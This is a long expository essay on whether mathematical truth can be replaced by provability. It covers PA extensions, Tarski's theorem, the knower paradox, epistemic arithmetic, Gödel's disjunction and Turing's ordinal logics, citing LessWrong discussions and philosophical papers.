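The last column is "no" at every stage. Each axiom added up to a given stage states that no number codes a certain kind of proof. Together these axioms are equivalent to one sentence of the form "for every z, D(z)", where D(z) can be settled by a finite check for each number z. Suppose some stage proved Goodstein's theorem. PA alone would then prove that for every starting number x there is a y such that either the sequence from x has reached 0 after y steps, or D(y) is false. Since the added axioms are true, D(y) is never false, so a program that looks for the first such y always finds the length of the sequence. PA would therefore prove that a program computing these lengths always halts. But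 the lengths of Goodstein sequences eventually outgrow the output of every program that PA can prove always halts, so no stage proves the theorem.

A different extension, PA with uniform reflection for PA, does prove that every sequence reaches 0, because PA proves "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". "One system up" can therefore mean different systems, and an agent that keeps adding consistency statements may never reach the one it needs.

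### Some consistent extension

Suppose "P is true" means that some consistent extension of PA proves P. Then every sentence that PA does not refute counts as true. If PA does not prove ¬P, then PA + P is consistent, and it proves P because P is one of its axioms. Conversely, no consistent extension of PA proves a sentence that PA refutes. The definition is therefore equivalent to ¬Prov_PA('¬P'). PA refutes neither Con(PA) nor ¬Con(PA), so both count as true, and B and C are both right.

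Defining truth as provability in some consistent extension of PA works for "or" but fails on "and", the reverse of "provable in PA". If "P or Q" is consistent with PA, then at least one of P and Q is, as with truth. But Con(PA) and its negation both count as true, while their conjunction does not, because it is a contradiction. Requiring every consistent extension to prove P does not help, because only the theorems of PA would then count as true. If PA does not prove P, then PA + ¬P is a consistent extension that does not prove P.

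A could impose a stricter condition on extensions, such as that they prove no false Σ₁ sentences. This excludes ¬Con(PA) but admits both Goodstein's theorem and its negation. The argument about the chain also works with any true Π₁ sentences in place of the consistency statements, so PA together with all true Π₁ sentences still does not prove Goodstein's theorem. PA with the negation of the theorem is therefore consistent with every true Π₁ sentence. It follows that it proves no false Σ₁ sentence, because the negation of a false Σ₁ sentence is a true Π₁ sentence.

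An even stricter condition is ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if it never proves "there is an x such that F(x)" while refuting F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on for every number. This condition excludes the negation of Goodstein's theorem, because PA proves for each number that its sequence ends. But a participant in the discussion of *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* points out that even an ω-consistent theory can be unsound.

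No condition that A can state in arithmetic avoids this problem. Let F be any arithmetical condition that all sound extensions of PA meet. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence K that PA proves equivalent to "PA + K does not meet F".

1. Suppose K is true. Then PA + K has only true axioms, so it is sound and meets F.
2. But K is equivalent to the statement that PA + K does not meet F, so K is false, which contradicts the supposition.
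3. K is therefore false, and so PA + K does meet F.
4. PA + K is an extension that meets F and proves a false sentence, namely K.

PA + ¬K also meets F, because ¬K is true. If "true" means "provable in some extension that meets F", then K and ¬K are both true.

### Some sound extension

If A requires the extension to be sound, the definition picks out exactly the true sentences. If P is true, then PA + P is a sound extension that proves P. Conversely, everything a sound extension proves is true. The moving-target objection doesn't apply to this version, since the set of sentences provable in some sound extension of PA never changes.

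A system is sound if all its theorems are true, so to find out whether PA + P is sound, A has to find out whether P is true. Going through a stronger system therefore doesn't help. A also can't replace "sound" with an arithmetical condition that picks out the same extensions, because the argument with K shows that any arithmetical condition broad enough to admit all of them also admits an unsound one.

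It is still correct that a sentence is true if and only if some sound extension of PA proves it, and someone who already understands "true" can prove this. This equivalence probably also explains why the original proposal sounds plausible. When people say that a stronger system proves Con(PA), they have in mind systems they already believe, such as set theory or B's theory. C's theory, PA + ¬Con(PA), is also stronger than PA, but nobody offers it as evidence that PA is inconsistent.

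### One named system

A could instead choose a single system S and call a sentence true if S proves it. A natural choice is ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, which proves Con(PA), every consistency statement in the chain, and Goodstein's theorem. A program can list the theorems of ZFC, so A can define Prov_ZFC in arithmetic with a fixed meaning.

If S is sound, it leaves some truths unproved. UNC's *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011), a handout from a course on computation, has a short proof that uses programs instead of a Gödel sentence. Let Q be a program that takes a number i, searches S for a proof that program number i never halts on input i, and halts if it finds one. Let j be Q's own number. If Q halted on j, S would have a proof that Q never halts on j, so S would be unsound. Q therefore never halts on j, but S has no proof of this, because Q would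 have found it and halted.

A would face a conflict even without looking for such sentences. To use the definition, A must be willing to infer P from "S proves P", for every P. This is local reflection for S, and it implies Con(S). A can also prove the second incompleteness theorem for S, so it concludes that S does not prove Con(S). A therefore asserts Con(S) and also asserts that Con(S) is not "true", since it defined "true" as "provable in S". A could remove this conflict by switching to a stronger system that proves Con(S), but the same conflict would then arise over the consistency of that system.

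A LessWrong post from September 2014, *Consistent extrapolated beliefs about math?*, approaches the problem through belief. The poster believes what ZFC proves about the integers, and has the intuition that these beliefs are consistent because the integers exist. Suppose some process worked out everything the poster would end up believing about the integers. The result would be a program that prints sentences belonging to some theory. If that theory is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The poster proposes giving up the intuition now and believing that all of one's beliefs about the integers follow from some particular, as yet unknown theory.

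A commenter replies that the intuition may be harmless. Believing that a set of one's beliefs is consistent doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem if that belief isn't itself in the set, and a stronger theory may well prove a weaker one consistent. The poster agrees and adds that this fits the original conclusion, since some larger theory could cover both the beliefs and the belief that they are consistent.

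The poster may be right that one theory covers everything a given person will ever believe about the integers. But "true" would still not mean "provable in that theory". If the theory is sound, the statement that it is consistent is a truth about the integers that the person never comes to believe.

### The next system after the agent's own

Suppose that for an agent at stage Tn, "true" means "provable in Tn+1". On Monday A reasons from T0. Con(T0) counts as true, even though A can't prove it yet, but Con(T1) does not. On Tuesday A adopts T1, "true" comes to mean "provable in T2", and Con(T1) now counts as true, even though no fact about numbers has changed.

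In this version, the meaning of "true" really does change as an agent adds axioms. Like "provable from my current axioms", it can make some of A's old notes wrong. And if B is a stage ahead of A, they can disagree about whether Con(T1) is "true" even though each is right about what its next system proves. A and B introduced the word "true" to get rid of such disagreements.

A also could not rely on this definition without undermining it. Relying on it means inferring P from "the next system after mine proves P". If A's theory T proved every such conditional, it would prove that the next system is consistent. Since the next system extends T, T would also prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. An agent can trust the next system without inconsistency only if it has already adopted axioms that go beyond that system, and then "the next system after mine" refers to a different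 system.

### Some system on a computable schedule

A could avoid this dependence on its current position by listing the whole chain in advance. "True" would then mean "provable in at least one of T0, T1, T2 and so on". This definition covers every consistency statement in the chain and means the same to every agent at every stage.

But the definition is equivalent to provability in a single theory. Let Tω be the theory that has all the axioms of all the stages. Any proof from Tω uses only finitely many axioms, and some stage Tk contains all of them. Tω therefore proves exactly the sentences that at least one stage proves. Tω is a theory in the ordinary sense, because a program can list its axioms by going through the stages in order, and it is sound because every stage is. By the second incompleteness theorem, Tω does not prove Con(Tω), so no stage proves it either. An agent can add this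 sentence as an axiom and continue past the finite stages, but if one program generates the longer schedule, provability at some stage is again equivalent to provability in a single theory.

The argument doesn't depend on what the schedule adds at each step. Some steps could add a reflection principle and others a new axiom about sets. If the systems on the schedule don't extend one another, A can combine all their theorems and take everything that follows from them. As long as every system is sound, the resulting theory is also sound and has its own Gödel sentence.

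Olcott (2024) argues the opposite in the philosophy-forum thread *Does Tarski Undefinability apply to HOL ?*, claiming that a sentence unprovable in one order of logic is always provable in the next, so a formal system that includes all the orders cannot be incomplete. Even if every order's unprovable sentence is provable one order up, it doesn't follow that every sentence is provable or refutable at some order. Gödel's original paper had already settled the question for the finite orders by showing that his system P, which contains all the finite types together, is incomplete if it is ω-consistent.

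A commenter on *Consistent extrapolated beliefs about math?* hoped to get around Gödel's theorem with transfinite induction, which extends ordinary induction beyond the finite numbers and which Gerhard Gentzen had used to prove PA consistent. The poster replied that ZFC can formalise Gentzen's proof and is still subject to Gödel's theorem. So is any program that prints theorems, however it works internally.

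### How much the objection proves

Tarski's theorem applies to every version except "some sound extension." If an arithmetical formula defines which systems qualify, then "some qualifying system proves x" is also arithmetical, so it must leave out a true sentence or include a false one. "Some consistent extension" includes false sentences, a named sound system leaves out true ones, and "the next system" leaves out different truths at different times. The moving-target objection is precisely that such a formula must fail in one of these ways, and it applies to every arithmetical definition of truth, including those that don't mention provability.

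Some people go further and conclude that mathematical truth is only ever truth within a system. *Liar Paradox Revisited*, another LessWrong post, treats the truth of "snow is white" as depending on the world, but describes mathematical truth as a convenient way of talking about our rules of inference within a particular system. On a strict version of this view, Con(PA) is true in B's system and false in C's, and there is no further question of whether it is true.

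But "B's system proves Con(PA)" is equivalent to an arithmetical sentence, so the relativist has to say which system it is true in. C's system proves that PA proves 0 = 1, but PA does not prove 0 = 1. If relativists say that C's system is wrong about this, they accept an arithmetical fact that is not relative to any system. If they do not, they lose any fixed account of what each system proves, and they need that account to say what is true in each system.

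Relativists could reply that Σ₁ sentences are a special case. If a proof exists, anyone can check it, so facts about what a system proves might hold absolutely even if other arithmetical facts do not. This distinction is reasonable, but the moving-target objection depends on claims such as "T1 does not prove Con(T1)", which is a Π₁ sentence that no finite check can establish. Anyone who uses the objection to argue that truth is relative therefore has to treat some Π₁ sentences as absolutely true.

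It also doesn't follow that no language can define arithmetical truth. MW (2020), in *Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 15*, observes that Tarski's two most famous results are the undefinability of truth and the definition of truth. They are compatible because the definition uses a richer language than the one whose truths it defines. Suppose a language can talk about sets of numbers as well as numbers. It can define a sentence of arithmetic as true if its code belongs to a set X that meets four conditions:

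- The code of "s = t" is in X if and only if s and t have the same value.
- The code of ¬P is in X if and only if the code of P is not.
- The code of "P and Q" is in X if and only if the codes of both P and Q are.
- The code of "for every y, P(y)" is in X if and only if the code of P(n) is in X for every numeral n.

(The other logical words are definable from these.) The conditions determine the truth of the shortest sentences first, and then of longer sentences from shorter ones, so exactly one set of sentence codes meets them all. The definition doesn't mention proofs or axioms. It begins with "there is a set X", so it isn't an arithmetical formula, and Weaver notes that it needs more infinitary resources than PA has. He considers it rigorous and philosophically unproblematic, apart from any worries about infinity itself.

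### Truth predicates also form a hierarchy

Defenders of provability can reply that Tarski's "true" also changes with the language. The language with sets of numbers can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself. Defining truth for its sentences takes a richer language, which cannot define its own truth either. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* mentions such a hierarchy of languages as one response to the liar paradox. If A needs a hierarchy in either case, it isn't obvious why "true" is any better than "provable in the next system".

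Let True0 be the truth predicate for arithmetic, and let True1 be the truth predicate for the language that also has sets of numbers. For any arithmetical sentence P, True0('P') and True1('P') are both equivalent to P, so the two predicates agree about P. Moving from True0 to True1 gives A a predicate that also applies to sentences about sets, but it doesn't change which arithmetical sentences count as true. Moving from "provable in T1" to "provable in T2" makes Con(T1) provable, even though A could already write that sentence down at the start.

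So if A writes "Con(T1) is true" or "¬Con(T1) is not true" in its archive, meaning True0, moving to a richer language never forces it to revise the note. A still needs axioms to find out which arithmetical sentences are true, and it learns more of them as it adds axioms, but the meaning of "true" stays the same.

Weaver makes a stronger version of the complaint. He thinks that a hierarchy of truth predicates conflicts with the intuition that truth is a single quality, and that it hides a circularity. Tarski counts W as a truth predicate for a language if "W('P') if and only if P" holds for every sentence P of the language. Someone who says that all these equivalences hold is saying that they are all true, which requires a notion of truth for a broader language. Weaver calls this the "Tarskian catastrophe".

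Tarski's solution was to require only that a theory in the metalanguage prove each equivalence. Weaver replies that this makes the predicate nearly useless, because one cannot derive general laws such as "for all P and Q, if P and P → Q are true, so is Q" from the separate equivalences. Any proof uses only finitely many of the equivalences, and those are compatible with the law failing for some other sentences. The argument that PA is consistent depends on this law.

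The difficulty is serious for someone who wants one notion of truth that applies to every language, but it doesn't affect A if A only wants to discuss the truth of arithmetical sentences. The definition with the set X doesn't presuppose a general notion of truth, and its conditions apply to all sentences at once, so the general laws follow from it. Weaver himself says that one can "quarantine" arithmetical truth in this way.

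### Mathematics that no single theory expresses

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, ran into the hierarchy when he considered what an agent might value. He remarked in a LessWrong discussion that each part of mathematics he cares about may have some formal theory that can express it, but that, because of Tarski's theorem, no single theory can express them all. If he wants to write a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how much he values them) that includes everything he cares about, no theory seems to be expressive enough to write it in.

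One participant asked Dai to explain why a single theory would not be enough. Another supposed that he cares about much of mathematics, including, at each stage, something like Morse–Kelley set theory as a whole and not only what it implies about sets. Morse–Kelley describes both sets and classes, which are collections that may be too large to be sets. It can define truth for all sentences about sets, but not for all sentences about classes. If Dai cares which sentences about classes are true, he needs a richer language to define truth for them, and the same problem then arises for that language.

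*Consistent extrapolated beliefs about math?* deals, by its poster's description, with a related but simpler question, about mathematical beliefs rather than mathematical values. The answers may well differ. A program could print all the mathematical sentences a person will ever believe, and a single theory would then cover them. But a person may care whether a sentence is true without ever finding out, so their values can extend to sentences that no such program prints.

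A commenter on *Unsolved Problems in Philosophy Part 1*, a LessWrong discussion of the liar paradox, makes a similar point about language. Whether a sentence is true is part of mathematics or logic, so a formal language that cannot discuss the truth of its own sentences cannot discuss all of mathematics. The natural language people use has no obvious restriction of this kind, but it contains paradoxes they don't know how to resolve. A participant in the exchange about Dai's remark doubts that this gives people much of an advantage, since someone could easily program an AI to reason in an inconsistent system and print the same absurdities that people do.

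Dai's conclusion seems right for an agent that cares about the truth of sentences at every level of the hierarchy. Such an agent needs every one of the richer languages, because no single one includes all the others. But an agent that cares only about the natural numbers needs just one language richer than that of arithmetic, because the truth predicate for arithmetic applies to every sentence it cares about.

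## Whether "provable by any means" can replace truth

The definitions of truth that failed all defined "provable" in terms of formal systems. A could instead call a sentence provable if some correct argument establishes it, whatever axioms the argument uses and whenever someone finds it, without naming or describing any system. If PA is sound, Con(PA) is then provable on Monday, before A adopts it, and still provable on Tuesday. ¬Con(PA), which is C's axiom, is never provable, because no correct argument establishes it. So what counts as provable no longer seems to change when A adds axioms.

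Gödel called provability by any means "absolute provability". *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) explains his distinction between "objective" mathematics, all the true propositions, and "subjective" mathematics, all the demonstrable ones. Con(PA) is undecidable only relative to PA, since one can prove it in a higher system. This does not settle whether every truth can be proved in some such way.

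The answer depends on what it means to say that an agent "can" prove something. On one reading, Horsten's reasoner Peter can prove only what follows from the axioms he already knows, and his theorems form a single theory. Gödel objected in 1972 that "the mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". Horsten therefore adopts a second reading, on which Peter can prove a sentence if he will eventually have axioms and rules from which it follows, perhaps by reflecting on the ones he has. A third reading covers whatever Peter could have proved in other possible circumstances. Horsten sets it aside because we know too little about how far Peter's abilities could grow and still be human abilities.

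The second reading suits A, which adds axioms over time, but it doesn't settle which sentences qualify. If A extends its axioms systematically, a program may be able to list everything A will ever prove, in which case "provable" again means provable in one theory. If A chooses axioms unsystematically, nothing limits how complicated the resulting set is. Horsten imagines Peter accepting infinitely many new axioms about very large sets. A program might be able to list all these axioms, or they might form a set far too complicated for any program to list.

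Absolute provability has one advantage over Prov_T. An argument for a false conclusion is not a proof in this sense, so Peter can assert "if I can prove it, it is so" about every sentence, practically as an axiom, and it follows that he cannot prove 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, no consistent theory T proves all the corresponding conditionals for Prov_T. Horsten concludes that even if some theory had exactly Peter's theorems, its arithmetical provability predicate would not fully express "Peter can prove".

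### Truth as the existence of a proof

Intuitionists regard mathematics as a mental construction and hold that a mathematical sentence is true if a proof of it exists. Sundholm, in *Existence, Proof and Truth-Making*, classes this as an account on which every truth has something that makes it true, in this case a proof. If the intuitionists are right, A doesn't need a notion of truth separate from provability. But Raatikainen, in *Conceptions of truth in intuitionism*, finds that intuitionists have meant quite different things by "exists".

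On the simplest view, "provable" means that someone has actually found a proof. Michael Dummett pointed out that if truth is provability in this sense, and an indirect proof (a method for obtaining a direct one) is enough, then an "or" statement can be true when neither half is. For example, we have a method that decides whether any given number is prime or composite. For some enormous number n, "n is prime or n is composite" would therefore be true, but neither half would be true until someone ran the method. A had the same problem with "provable in PA".

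Dummett loosened the requirement so that a sentence is true if we possess a means of proving it, whether or not we know that we do. This fixes the example, but truth still changes with time. Raatikainen imagines that Bob conjectures a hypothesis H, which the methods of his day cannot decide but people later prove by new methods. Bob's conjecture was surely correct when he made it, but on Dummett's account H was not yet true. The account also can't explain why new methods have to be sound. If Con(PA) has no truth value until A adopts an axiom that settles it, A does nothing wrong by adopting C's axiom.

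Dag Prawitz removed time from the definition by counting a sentence as true if a proof of it exists in an abstract, tenseless sense, even if nobody ever finds it. Dummett objected that such a proof must either exist or not exist, and if a sentence with no proof is false, then every sentence is true or false, as classical mathematicians believe. Prawitz replied that one can read "exists or does not exist" intuitionistically, without assuming that one or the other must hold. Raatikainen thinks this is circular, because intuitionists explain what "or" means by describing what counts as a proof.

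If a true sentence is one that it is possible to prove, the definition also depends on what "possible" means. Per Martin-Löf takes it to mean logically possible. Raatikainen replies that logic rules out neither a proof of Goldbach's conjecture nor a proof of its negation, so the conjecture and its negation would both be true. Defining truth as "provable in some consistent extension" has the same defect. If "possible" instead means compatible with mathematical truth, the definition is circular, as is "provable in some sound extension".

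By Tarski's theorem, even a successful account could not define A in arithmetic. An arithmetical formula could not define the acceptable axioms either, because provability from them would then also be definable in arithmetic. Raatikainen argues that this is a problem for intuitionists who equate truth with provability and also say that we can recognise a proof when we see one. Recognising a proof requires recognising its axioms, and the set of acceptable axioms would be as inaccessible as classical arithmetical truth.

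### A sentence that denies its own provability

A could still add "provable by any means" to its language as a new, undefined predicate P(x). Let T be A's theory with this predicate. The agent would expect two principles to hold for every sentence X:

- T proves P('X') → X, because whatever is provable is so.
- If T proves X, then T proves P('X'), because A has just established X.

Together they lead to a contradiction. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that is equivalent to "D is not provable by any means".

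1. T proves D ↔ ¬P('D'), by the choice of D.
2. T proves P('D') → D, by the first principle.
3. From lines 1 and 2, T proves P('D') → ¬P('D'), and therefore ¬P('D').
4. From lines 1 and 3, T proves D.
5. T has proved D, so it proves P('D'), by the second principle.
6. Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other.

In words, A shows that nobody can prove D, and in doing so proves D.

John Myhill published this result in 1960. According to Horsten, logicians usually credit it to a paper by David Kaplan and Richard Montague from the same year, but Myhill seems to have found it independently. Montague published a broader treatment in 1963. The result, known as the paradox of the knower, needs weaker assumptions than the liar because the second principle applies only to sentences that T has proved. Prov_T avoids the paradox because it does not satisfy the first principle.

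### Provability as an operator

Constructing D requires a predicate that applies to codes of sentences. In 1933 Gödel proposed treating informal provability as an operator K, which attaches directly to a sentence as "not" does, so that KX means "it is provable that X". Since K does not apply to a variable for codes, the diagonal lemma cannot produce a sentence X equivalent to "not KX".

Stewart Shapiro's epistemic arithmetic, from 1985, adds this operator to PA. In Koellner's version it has the following axioms, besides those of PA:

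- KX, for every logical truth X.
- If K(X → Y) and KX, then KY.
- KX → X.
- KX → KKX.

The induction axioms also cover formulas that contain K, and every axiom still holds with K in front of it. So K(KX → X) is an axiom for every X. When X is 0 = 1, the theory proves K¬K(0 = 1), meaning it is provable that no one can prove 0 = 1.

This does not contradict Gödel's second theorem, because K is not the theory's arithmetical provability predicate. Horsten describes an interpretation, due to Myhill, on which KX means "X is a theorem of epistemic arithmetic" and all the axioms are true. The sentence ¬K(0 = 1) then expresses the theory's consistency, but the theory can't prove that it does, and it still doesn't prove its own arithmetical consistency sentence, Con(T). The axioms also hold if KX means X. They are therefore compatible with absolute provability being as limited as provability in a single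 formal theory or as extensive as truth.

The operator also has a practical limitation. A cannot use K to write its note "every sentence in the archive is provable", because that requires a variable that ranges over sentences. Koellner uses an extended system with a truth predicate for the language of epistemic arithmetic. The note becomes "for every sentence in the archive, the result of putting K in front of it is true". This blocks D because the truth predicate doesn't apply to sentences that contain it. But A now needs "true", which it set out to avoid, to make general statements about provability.

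### Giving up one of the two principles

A could keep the predicate and drop the second principle. Lines 1 to 4 of the derivation would still hold, so A would prove D and also assert that D is not provable by any means. P would fail to apply to D, which A had proved, so "provable" would be a poor name for P.

Dropping the first principle works better. Weaver (2011), in *Truth and the Liar Paradox*, keeps it only as a rule. Someone who has proved that X is provable may infer X, but may not assert the conditional "if X is provable, then X" for every X. He argues from the constructive reading of "if … then", on which a proof of the conditional is a method for turning any proof that X is provable into a proof of X. The obvious method is to return the argument that supposedly proves X, but this works only if proofs are reliable, which is what the conditional was supposed to establish.

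Weaver accepts the converse conditional, "if X, then X is provable", because on the constructive reading a proof of X is also a proof that X is provable. He then argues that D is false. If D held, it would not be provable, because D is equivalent to "D is not provable", but it would also be provable by the conditional he accepts. Since D is false, "D is not provable" is false as well. In classical logic, D would then be provable, the rule would yield D, and the contradiction would return. Weaver uses intuitionistic logic, which does not allow the step from "it is false that D is not provable" to "D is provable". He reports that another of his papers proves the consistency of a formal system for this kind of reasoning.

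For A, this means giving up "X or not X" as a general law, at least when X concerns provability. A also can't assert that 0 = 1 is unprovable. A has already proved ¬D, so if D were provable too, combining the two proofs would give a proof of 0 = 1. If A asserted that no such proof exists, it could conclude that D is not provable. D would then follow, which contradicts ¬D. A therefore has to leave open whether correct methods of proof lead to 0 = 1, though it can say that 0 = 1 is false. Weaver accepts this. He thinks a proof of the liar-like sentence would be disastrous, but that we are not entitled to deny that one might exist.

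He calls provability the constructive notion of truth and applies it to every sentence. But he keeps classical truth predicates for limited languages, and the language of arithmetic is clearly one. So he doesn't ask A to replace arithmetical truth with provability.

### Methods borrowed from theories of truth

Some theories of truth let a language contain its own truth predicate by dropping some of the properties people expect of truth. In *Proving Unprovability*, Whittle (2017) adapts methods of this kind from Saul Kripke, Anil Gupta and Haim Gaifman. He extends a theory that someone accepts to a theory S with a new predicate that means "provable in S". S can prove many facts about what it cannot prove, including that it is consistent.

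Gödel's second theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes conditions, on both the provability predicate and the theory, that Whittle is willing to relax. In the approach based on Gaifman's work, S is not closed under classical logic. It can prove that its own version of D is unprovable in S without proving D, even though that is what D states. An agent that reasoned this way would have to avoid asserting some consequences of what it asserts.

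Whittle contrasts his approach with an easier way to get a theory that proves its own consistency. This theory modifies PA by counting a proof of X only if PA has no proof of ¬X that is as short or shorter (and similarly when X is itself a negation). The new theory can prove its own consistency because its definition of proof guarantees it. If PA is consistent, the two theories have the same theorems. But the same change would make Gottlob Frege's inconsistent system for arithmetic consistent, so proving consistency in this sense doesn't show whether the original axioms were any good.

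These methods could help A reason about its own proofs, but they don't give it the notion it was looking for. Whittle's predicate means "provable in S", and he finds it plausible that any theory we can accept corresponds to a formal system. If S corresponds to a formal system and is sound, then some arithmetical truth is not provable in it.

### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture in 1951, Gödel argued that at least one of the following holds:

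- No program lists exactly the sentences that are absolutely provable.
- Some arithmetical sentence is absolutely undecidable, which means that no proof of any kind establishes either it or its negation.

People often state the first half as "the mind surpasses every machine", where "the mind" is an idealised mathematician with no limits on time or memory. The argument assumes only that whatever is absolutely provable is true. Suppose a program lists exactly the absolutely provable sentences. The corresponding theory is sound, so by the first incompleteness theorem it leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. It doesn't prove the negation either, because the negation is false. That truth is therefore absolutely undecidable.

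Both halves of Gödel's disjunction could be true. Gödel believed that only the first was, but he did not claim to have proved this. He called the disjunction itself a "mathematically established fact".

The second half would permanently separate truth from provability. Every unprovable truth that A has met so far was unprovable in some particular system, and A could hope to prove it in another. But A could not prove an absolutely undecidable truth X, however it extended its axioms by correct reasoning. A could still add X as an axiom, but it would have no grounds for choosing X over ¬X. X would therefore be "provable in some sound extension" but not "provable by any means".

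A could never identify a particular truth that isn't absolutely provable, because establishing it would make it absolutely provable. Part of the earlier case for using only "provable" therefore still holds. But A may have to accept the general claim that such truths exist, and "provable" alone can't express that claim.

Intuitionists have an argument against the second half. Suppose that neither X nor ¬X is provable. If truth is provability, then "X is not provable" is true only if it has a proof. That proof would show that any proof of X leads to an absurdity. For an intuitionist, this is a proof of ¬X, which contradicts the assumption that ¬X is not provable. The argument is valid if truth is provability, but that is the claim in dispute. A classical reasoner can hold that X has no proof without thinking that this must be provable.

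### Whether either half can be proved

J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that the incompleteness theorems establish the first half. They reasoned that a mathematician can see that a machine's theory is consistent, while the theory cannot prove this, so the mathematician is not that machine. Koellner replies that this works only for theories the mathematician can show to be sound. For example, the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, is equivalent to a Π₁ sentence, and PA with this sentence as an axiom is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. So anyone who could tell whether any given theory is consistent could also tell which Π₁ sentences are true. No program can do that, so assuming that a mathematician can already assumes that the mathematician is not a machine.

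Koellner uses epistemic arithmetic with the truth predicate to ask what any such argument could prove. William Reinhardt showed that this system proves Gödel's disjunction, which supports Gödel's description of it. But Reinhardt also showed that one can consistently add "some program lists exactly the absolutely provable sentences", so the system doesn't prove the disjunction's first half, that no program does this. Timothy Carlson later showed that one can also consistently add that this claim is absolutely provable. The system refutes only the stronger claim that some particular program can be absolutely proved to be the right one. As far as these axioms go, an idealised mind could therefore know that it is a machine, but not which machine it is.

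The axioms don't prove the second half either. If KX means X, all the axioms hold, and for every arithmetical sentence, either it or its negation is "provable". So A could accept the whole system and still not know whether absolute provability and arithmetical truth coincide.

Gödel hoped that a solution to the paradoxes about truth and proof would make the first half of his disjunction provable. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests a system called DTK, in which truth and absolute provability can both apply to sentences that mention them, as Penrose's later argument requires. DTK proves the disjunction, but it neither proves nor refutes either half. Strengthening the principles for absolute provability doesn't change this, and Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would either.

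The later argument is still in dispute. Koellner holds that two of its steps apply rules to sentences with no determinate truth value, and *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* responds that those sentences can be interpreted as about arithmetical formulas. Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* that a restricted version of the first half then becomes provable under certain conditions. This version is weaker than the claim that humans know more mathematics than any formalism derives, because it states only that the two differ. *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox* concludes, however, that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument.

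Nobody has settled what absolute provability is, which is part of the difficulty. Koellner notes that there is little agreement on how ideal the idealised mind should be. In epistemic arithmetic, this mind is assumed to know every logical truth, although most of them contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants this for the sake of argument but is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. A would have the same problem with "provable by any means", because it would have to decide which means count and for what sort of reasoner.

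## How far repeated reflection reaches

One way to make "provable by any means" definite is to restrict how A may extend its axioms. Suppose A starts from PA and adds only axioms that express trust in what it already accepts, such as consistency statements and reflection principles. The chain T0, T1, T2 and so on is an example, and A can continue past its union Tω by adding Con(Tω). In his doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), Turing asked whether a sequence like this proves every truth if it continues far enough. With a suitable reflection principle it does, which suggests that A could define "true" as "provable somewhere in the sequence".

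### Ordinals and their notations

Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and is followed by stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Stage ω·2 comes after all of those, and stages ω², ω³ and ω^ω come much later. These labels are ordinals, which number the positions in a well-ordered list. A list is well-ordered if stepping backwards through it always ends after finitely many steps. The natural numbers in their usual order have length ω. Moving 0 to the end gives the list 1, 2, 3, …, 0, which has length ω + 1, and putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives a list of length ω·2. The integers in their usual order are not well-ordered, because one can go down from 0 through −1, −2 and so on without end.

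Well-ordering guarantees that the stages are sound. If some stage were unsound, there would be an earliest one. But all the stages before it would be sound, so the axioms expressing trust in them would be true.

A can't express trust in stage ω just by naming the ordinal ω. Con(T) is a formula about proofs from T, so to write it down A needs a program that lists T's axioms. At the finite stages, A gets each program from the one before. At stage ω, it needs a single program that runs through all the finite stages. So A works with notations, which are numbers that code instructions for reaching an ordinal. Turing used a version of Stephen Kleene's system, which *Truth and Turing* gives in its modern form:

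- 0 is the notation for 0.
- If a is a notation for an ordinal, suc(a) is a notation for the next one.
- If program number e, given the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, outputs a series of notations in which each builds on the one before, then lim(e) is a notation for the first ordinal after all of theirs.

Every finite ordinal has exactly one notation, but ω has infinitely many. A program could reach ω through 0, 1, 2, 3, … or 0, 2, 4, 6, …, and infinitely many programs produce each sequence. To know that lim(e) is a notation, A has to know that program e halts on every input and that its outputs keep rising. No program can decide this in general, and no arithmetical formula even defines the set of notations.

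Let T(a) be the theory that A reaches by following the instructions in a. T(0) is PA, T(suc(a)) is T(a) plus Con(T(a)), and T(lim(e)) combines all the theories that e's outputs lead to. If a is a notation, T(a) is sound. But A can also follow the instructions in a number that is not a notation, and the resulting theory may be inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing’s and Feferman’s Results on Recursive Progressions* describes a program e that outputs suc(lim(e)) on input 0. (A program can use its own number, by a theorem of Kleene's that resembles the diagonal lemma.) T(lim(e)) then contains T(suc(lim(e))), which has the consistency of T(lim(e)) as an axiom. So T(lim(e)) proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

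### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π₁ sentence there is a notation a for ω + 1 such that T(a) proves the sentence. He deliberately used the faulty instructions just described. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is a Π₁ sentence, because a finite check settles whether any given even number is a sum of two primes. Suppose the conjecture is true, and let program e, on input n, check the even numbers above 2 and up to n. If all of them are sums of two primes, e outputs the notation for n. Otherwise it outputs suc(lim(e)).

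1. Since the conjecture is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. So lim(e) is a notation for ω, and suc(lim(e)) is a notation for ω + 1.
2. If the conjecture were false, e would output suc(lim(e)) from the first counterexample on. T(lim(e)) would then contain an axiom stating its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent.
3. Hence, if T(lim(e)) is consistent, the conjecture is true. PA can prove this conditional, because the argument in step 2 is elementary.
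4. T(suc(lim(e))) has the consistency of T(lim(e)) as an axiom, so it proves Goldbach's conjecture.

This does not help anyone find out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The proof in step 4 is trustworthy only if suc(lim(e)) is a notation, and it is a notation only if the conjecture is true. If A accepted suc(lim(e)) as a notation without proof and the conjecture were false, A's axioms would be inconsistent. Turing called the completeness result "of no value". He remarked that it provides a proof of Fermat's last theorem (then still open) if that theorem is true, but that accepting the notation would mean assuming the theorem.

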